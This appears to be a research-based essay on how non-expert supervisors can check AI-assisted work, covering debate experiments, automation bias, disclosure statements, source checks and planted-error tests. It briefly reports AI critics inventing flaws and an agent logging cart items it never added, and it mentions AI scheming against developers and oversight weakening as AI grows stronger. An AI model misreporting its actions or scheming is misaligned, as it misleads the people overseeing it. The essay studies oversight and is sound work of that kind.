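AI researchers face a more extreme version of this problem, because they want people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. *Scalable oversight* is the attempt to help a weaker judge assess stronger work, usually by using AI. One method is to have another AI system criticise the work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the AI critics sometimes invented problems.

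Another method is to break the task into parts that are easier to judge. The economist might not be able to assess a whole forecasting program, but she could check its assumptions about new housing, then about migration. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that some parts may remain so difficult that experts disagree about them. Breaking up the task still helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

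In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. By contrast, someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer hears only one side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that this everyday situation resembles "consultancy", the baseline researchers compare with debate. In earlier experiments, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

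*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people who weren't experts in the subjects under discussion. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological topics, and roughly half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two statements, either read a short debate or questioned a single AI adviser, and chose again. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

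| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate between two AI systems | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

People's answers became more accurate after a debate but not after advice from a single adviser. Even after a debate, they were still wrong about 42% of the time, which is far too often for a supervisor to rely on this method. The debate group also started about ten points lower than the adviser group, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which chance could easily produce in groups of this size.

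Before any debate, leading models serving as judges in the study answered about 85% to 93% of the questions correctly when the researchers hadn't given them a false belief. A participant would have done better to ask one of these models for its honest answer. The experiment shows that debate can improve human judgement, but not that it was the best way to answer these questions.

### When the AI reviewer is wrong

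A supervisor who isn't fluent with AI tools probably can't reliably tell when an AI reviewer is wrong, and most other people can't either. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. They combined three people's answers to each question. Overall accuracy was about the same with two kinds of AI help (61.7% and 64.5%) as without help (62.5%). But on questions the AI got wrong when answering alone, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with one kind of help and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the other.

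People with AI help corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes, although their average score didn't show this. The researchers didn't establish that the help caused the whole drop. The drop is still a bad sign for a supervisor who hopes to rely on an AI reviewer to catch what she misses, because she most needs her own judgement when the reviewer is wrong.

These experiments didn't compare fluent judges with others. Fluency might help a supervisor see that a second copy of the same model may repeat the first one's mistakes, or that a critic can invent a fault. People who don't know the work seem particularly likely to hand over the checking too. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), novices at a data task tended to approve what agents had decided, and sometimes had agents check the work instead of reviewing it themselves.

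It may help to ask an AI reviewer for evidence rather than a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check facts in AI-written sentences. The raters relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence. Their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results and quotations. In the best arrangement, the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people judged the rest using this evidence. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. However, the benefit of the evidence disappeared as raters gained practice.

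The economist could use this method without much fluency. She could have an AI reviewer show her the rows of data behind each figure and judge them herself, instead of asking it whether the report is sound. This would help her catch a wrong number, but it would be much less help in catching an omission.

### Fluency gaps and capability gaps

Learning can close a fluency gap because someone can teach the missing knowledge. A *capability gap* exists when no human can fully judge the output, however well they know the tool and the work. A supervisor can tell the two apart by asking whether any expert with enough time could find the errors.

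Dissanayake and colleagues planted the hidden faults in their experiment themselves, so fixing them was clearly within human ability. Participants fixed 28% of the faults in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the improvement, but the result suggests that people can improve quickly when they find out what they missed.

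Much of the apparent capability gap is a shortage of time or domain expertise. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produce. More reviewers would help with that, and a firm that lacks expertise can bring in someone who knows the subject.

A real capability gap is harder to demonstrate. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives an example from AI research, where a judge must decide how much one experiment reveals about whether a future AI system is scheming (secretly working against its developers). Experts may disagree about this, and training in how to use AI tools would not resolve the disagreement.

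Experiments on scalable oversight rarely test this kind of gap. Researchers need to know the right answers to score the judges, so they usually give non-experts questions that experts can already answer. Carro and colleagues' results therefore apply most directly to supervisors who lack domain expertise. It's unclear how well debate works when nobody knows the answer, and the early signs aren't encouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a study of four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

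Training the economist to use agents could help her ask better questions about the rental report, but it wouldn't let her verify a forecast that no economist can assess. Limits on what an agent may do are useful in both cases because they don't depend on judging its output. An investment director can cap how much money an agent trades, even if they can't evaluate its strategy or find anyone who can.

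## Which working arrangements make up for a supervisor's lack of fluency?

A supervisor who doesn't know an AI tool can make up for much of the gap with checks that happen every time, because they don't depend on her suspecting a problem. In the invented example of the economist's 100 reports, a required source check prevented most of the extra errors. There is much less evidence from real workplaces. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which covers AI-written code, leaves for future research the question of which kinds of evidence, such as logs or written reasons, improve a review.

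The table compares six common arrangements. People can comply with most of them without really checking anything.

| Arrangement | What it can catch | Main cost | How it becomes a formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of where AI was used | Nothing directly, but it tells the reviewer where to look | A few minutes, and some trust in the author | Everyone pastes the same sentence |
| Record of instructions and inputs | Wrong files and leading requests | Reading time, and care with confidential data | Nobody opens it |
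| Check of every source | Invented sources, false quotations, misdescribed sources | Several minutes a source | The checker confirms only that the source exists |
| Oral explanation by the author | Reasoning that the author doesn't understand | Up to half an hour for at least two people | The author rehearses answers to familiar questions |
| Second reviewer who knows the tool | Errors typical of the tool | A skilled person's time | Each reviewer relies on the other |
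| Limits on which tasks may use AI | Prevents errors in work that is hard to check | The time AI would have saved | Staff ignore the limit |

### Statements of AI use

Knowing that AI produced a piece of work sometimes improves the review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study in which 28 participants were bad at recognising AI-generated code. When the researchers told them which code was AI-generated, they checked it more and repaired it better. But *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 385 developers in which a label naming AI as the author had no detectable effect on which changes they accepted.

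In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing code. The practitioners looked at code for longer when a label attributed it to AI, up to 60% longer for complex code, but they didn't scan it more closely. The label also showed a prompt, which 14 of them used in their review. The researchers didn't count the errors the practitioners found.

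A supervisor who can't judge the work may also judge it by whether it is labelled as human or AI work. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, had 125 people choose between two AI-written fixes for a security fault, then falsely told them that a person had written one. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human fix.

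Disclosure rules often produce little information. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that 70% of journals had AI policies, mostly requiring disclosure, yet only 76 of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed any AI use. Disclosure was far more common at two computer science conferences that provided a checklist or encouraged a separate section. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosure statements in 40% of papers at one and 64% at the other. The studies cover different fields, but giving people a specific place to disclose AI use probably helps.

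It doesn't make the statements informative, though. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 submissions. Authors accepted responsibility for the AI-assisted work in only 2% of statements at one conference and 23% at the other.

A supervisor will learn more by asking which passages or figures came from the tool and how the author checked them. She should ask every time, because 39% of freelancers in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) said they disclosed AI use only when a client asked.

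### Records of instructions and inputs

A record can reveal a wrong input that isn't visible in the finished work, but only if the record is accurate and somebody compares it with the result. In one session described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, an agent ordering food logged three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. The participant believed the log. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

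*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs by AI agents and found that 72% contained information that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A human reader might do better, but would have to find the contradiction in a long log.

A short summary plus the full saved session is therefore more useful than a transcript alone. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted literature reviews, recommends recording what the model proposed, what people overrode, and what they confirmed at the source. For the rental report, a half-page summary could list the data files and their dates, the main requests, and the figures the analyst checked. It shouldn't count how often he accepted the tool's suggestions, because the freelancers in Almog's experiment became less accurate when an evaluator could see how often they did so.

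### Checks against sources

A rule to "check the sources" is too vague. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, read the reviewer guidelines of six leading computing conferences. Only one encouraged reviewers to look up citations, without specifying how many. The reviewers they interviewed checked selectively and gave the task low priority. In a survey for *GhostCite*, 23 of 30 reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly.

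Links to sources don't make up for a supervisor's lack of fluency. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's users engaged with references more than users of the other chatbots tested, but clicked on them only about 12% of the time. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people who did verify an AI system's sources became better at judging when to rely on its answers, though they still relied on it too much.

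A better rule would have the checker open every source and mark the passage that supports the claim. The supervisor can then pick a few marked passages to read herself. She doesn't need to know the tool to do this, and a checker who falsely marks a source as checked risks being caught. Software can do some of the lookup, but in Verma's *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models that caught at least 93% of citations to the wrong case caught as few as 37% of wrong page references.

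People skip checking mainly because it takes time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines a one-page brief of company figures that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One analyst checks an AI draft against the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. Another reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The first analyst still saves almost an hour, but a manager who judges only by speed will prefer the second.

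The burden of checking citations may be growing in law. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, compared eight ChatGPT models released up to late 2025 and found that newer models cited more cases per document and cited less familiar cases. A professional duty to check hasn't been enough to prevent errors. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

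### Oral explanations

People can submit polished work that they don't understand. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) describe business students who submitted thoughtful project analyses, though many couldn't explain a single decision in their work when questioned in class. The oral exams in the study, conducted by an AI system, averaged 22 minutes in one term and 30 in the next. A supervisor can't question someone for that long about every memo, so she should save such questioning for work where a mistake would do serious harm.

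People who use AI can still understand the work they produce. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 people write one program by hand and another with a chatbot, then look for errors the researchers had planted in both. On average they found 11% more in the code they had written by hand. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood their code significantly less. A supervisor can't see this difference in the finished work, and so has good reason to ask the people who produced it how well they understand it.

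*A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) suggests a question that requires no fluency: "What did the AI decide that you didn't?" The analyst might answer that the chatbot dropped every district with missing rents, and the economist would know at once whether that matters.

Authors can rehearse with a chatbot the night before a supervisor questions them. According to the framework, an author who can answer unpredictable follow-up questions has learned the work by then. That seems right, but only if the questions really are unpredictable. The supervisor also needs honest answers, and *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) recommends treating a missing explanation as a gap to close before the work goes ahead, not as a reason to reject the work.

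### Second reviewers and limits

No published experiment seems to have measured how many more errors people catch when someone who knows the tool joins the review. Adding that person should help most when they look for things the supervisor doesn't, such as requests that invite the tool to make things up. Both reviewers should write down their findings before they talk. Otherwise each may assume the other has done the checking. In *Lexos*, five lawyers signed the briefs and nobody checked the citations.

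Limits are useful where no affordable check would catch the likely errors. Lijo offers a simple way to decide which tasks these are:

Break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

If using AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, it breaks even when an error takes 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes to fix. The economist should not use AI for a task where a typical error takes more than ten hours to fix. She can do this calculation without knowing the tool, but somebody has to audit finished work to find the error rate.

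A written limit may have little effect. He and Bu found no significant difference in the growth of AI-assisted writing between journals with AI policies and those without. This is only indirect evidence, because most of those policies required disclosure rather than banning anything. A technical limit, such as giving an agent no access to email, is harder to ignore.

### Dividing oversight between three people

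No single supervisor needs every ability if a firm divides the work sensibly.

| Role | What this person decides | What this person can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | Whether the conclusions are right and complete | Plausible errors that came from the inputs |
| Tool specialist | Whether the inputs, requests and permissions were sound | Results that make no sense in the rental market |
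| Manager | Whether to release the work, delay it or stop it | Anything that neither reviewer mentions |

Suppose that this year's rent file excludes heating bills and last year's included them. The tool specialist confirms that the analyst uploaded the right file and that the tool processed it correctly. The domain expert sees a 4% fall in rents and finds it plausible. Both approve the work, and the manager sees only their approvals. Unless someone checks further, the error reaches the client, who may not notice it either.

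The manager should be responsible for such gaps, because she is the only one who receives both reviews. She can find many of them without understanding either review in detail if each reviewer lists what they checked and what they took on trust. If the specialist took the definition of rent on trust and the expert took the data on trust, nobody has compared the definition with the data. She can then have one reviewer trace a few figures from the original file to the final sentence. She also needs the authority to miss a deadline so that the gap can be fixed.

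There is little direct evidence for this arrangement, but unclear responsibility seems to be a common problem. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 code reviewers, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review of AI-written code, compared with 14.6% for human-written code. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 44 runs in which an AI checker had wrongly approved something. In six runs, the error arose when one agent passed information to another, and in two, the original instructions were faulty. A reviewer who only compares the result with the instructions will miss errors in the instructions themselves.

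### Three months of oversight work

Even people who know the subject can lose interest in checking AI output. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz et al., 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. At that minimum, they would cover 480 in 12 weeks, about a fifth of the 2,493 interactions.

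The tutors found the workload manageable but the task repetitive, and one said it was "like a chore". They couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything, and they brought the task up less and less at weekly meetings. Only one tutor's sense of mastery grew with practice between weeks 5 and 9.

In week 9 the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could choose which conversations to review, share odd ones with each other, and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions. Seven of the eight tutors then reported more mastery, but they still doubted that their work mattered. The tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface, and the study measured how the work felt to them, not how many errors they caught.

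The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One realised they had seen a problem in one chat and the opposite problem in another. The researchers conclude that a better screen can't settle this, and that somebody has to set the standard and take responsibility for it. A law firm has the same problem if one partner counts a loose paraphrase as an error and another doesn't.

A firm that requires a weekly check should tell the checkers which problems they caught and what happened as a result. Checkers who stop believing in the check can still click through it without paying attention, which *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) calls "the appearance of oversight without its substance".

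### Testing a supervisor with planted errors

A firm can measure a supervisor's detection rate by planting known errors in copies of old work. Someone else should choose and list the errors, and include some clean documents to count false alarms. The supervisor should have her usual time to review the work. Oertel and colleagues hid the purpose of their study so that participants wouldn't read their code with unusual care. For the same reason, a firm can tell staff that it runs tests without saying when.

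The errors in the test should resemble real ones and range from obvious to subtle. They should include false quotations, wrong inputs and deleted facts. Deleted facts matter because all seven errors that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's test were omissions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), most AI systems caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones, and people probably do too, so a test full of absurd mistakes would overstate how well either catches real errors.

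If the supervisor finds 12 of 20 planted errors, her detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. She might miss anywhere from about a fifth to almost two-thirds of such errors. If she found 60 of 100, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 70%.

Results for each kind of error are even less certain. A supervisor who finds three of five omissions also scores 60%, but the interval is about 15% to 95%. A firm can combine results from several tests, but it should keep separate totals for each kind of error, because a good score on invented sources could hide a failure to notice omissions. Giving the same test to fluent and non-fluent supervisors would also provide the comparison that researchers still lack.

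### How fluency affects sampling

Supervisors who can't review everything can review a random sample, but a clean sample means less if the reviewer misses defects. Suppose she picks 59 items at random and finds no defect. If she would recognise every defect, the highest defect rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/59) ≈ 5%

If she would recognise only half of the defective items, the same result shows that the rate of recognisable defects is below 5%, so the total defect rate could be as high as about 10%. In general, she divides the first bound by her detection rate.

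| Share of defective items she recognises | Bound after 59 clean items | Clean items needed for a 5% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 59 |
| 60% | 8% | 99 |
| 50% | 10% | 119 |
| 20% | 25% | 299 |

Fluency helps a supervisor recognise a larger share of the defects in the work she samples. For invented studies, a checklist that requires her to open every source can do the same. If she can't recognise a certain kind of defect at all, she can't rule it out, however large the sample.

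The supervisor who found 12 of 20 planted errors could use the 60% row, but her true detection rate might be as low as 36%, which would raise the bound to about 14%. The sample also has to be random and should come from one tool doing one kind of task. A small firm might take a year to produce 59 comparable memos, and by then the tool will probably have changed.

### What the supervisor still has to know

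No study has tested how little knowledge is enough. Judging by the errors these arrangements have to catch, a supervisor needs to know at least that:

- the tool can invent sources, quotations and figures that look right, and can leave out something important without any sign of it;
- the result depends on the files and instructions the author supplied, and on whether the tool could open the sources it cites;
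- the tool's own explanation or assurance is not an independent check;
- an agent may be able to send, delete or buy things, and someone has to set those permissions;
- a good record on one task or version may not carry over to another.

A colleague could explain all this to the supervisor in an hour, using examples from the firm's own work. This won't make her good at using the tool, but she will know which checks to demand and why they are still needed when a draft looks clean.

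A supervisor who can't judge whether the conclusions are right should hand the review to a domain expert, however well she knows the tool. She should bring in a tool specialist if nobody can tell her what went into the work, or if an agent took actions she can't reconstruct. If she misses many of the errors planted to test her, or has no time that week to review the work properly, she should hand over that part of the review. In a law firm she remains answerable for anything she signs, so she still has to find out what the other reviewer checked. If no one available can check the work well enough for what is at stake, the firm shouldn't use AI for it.
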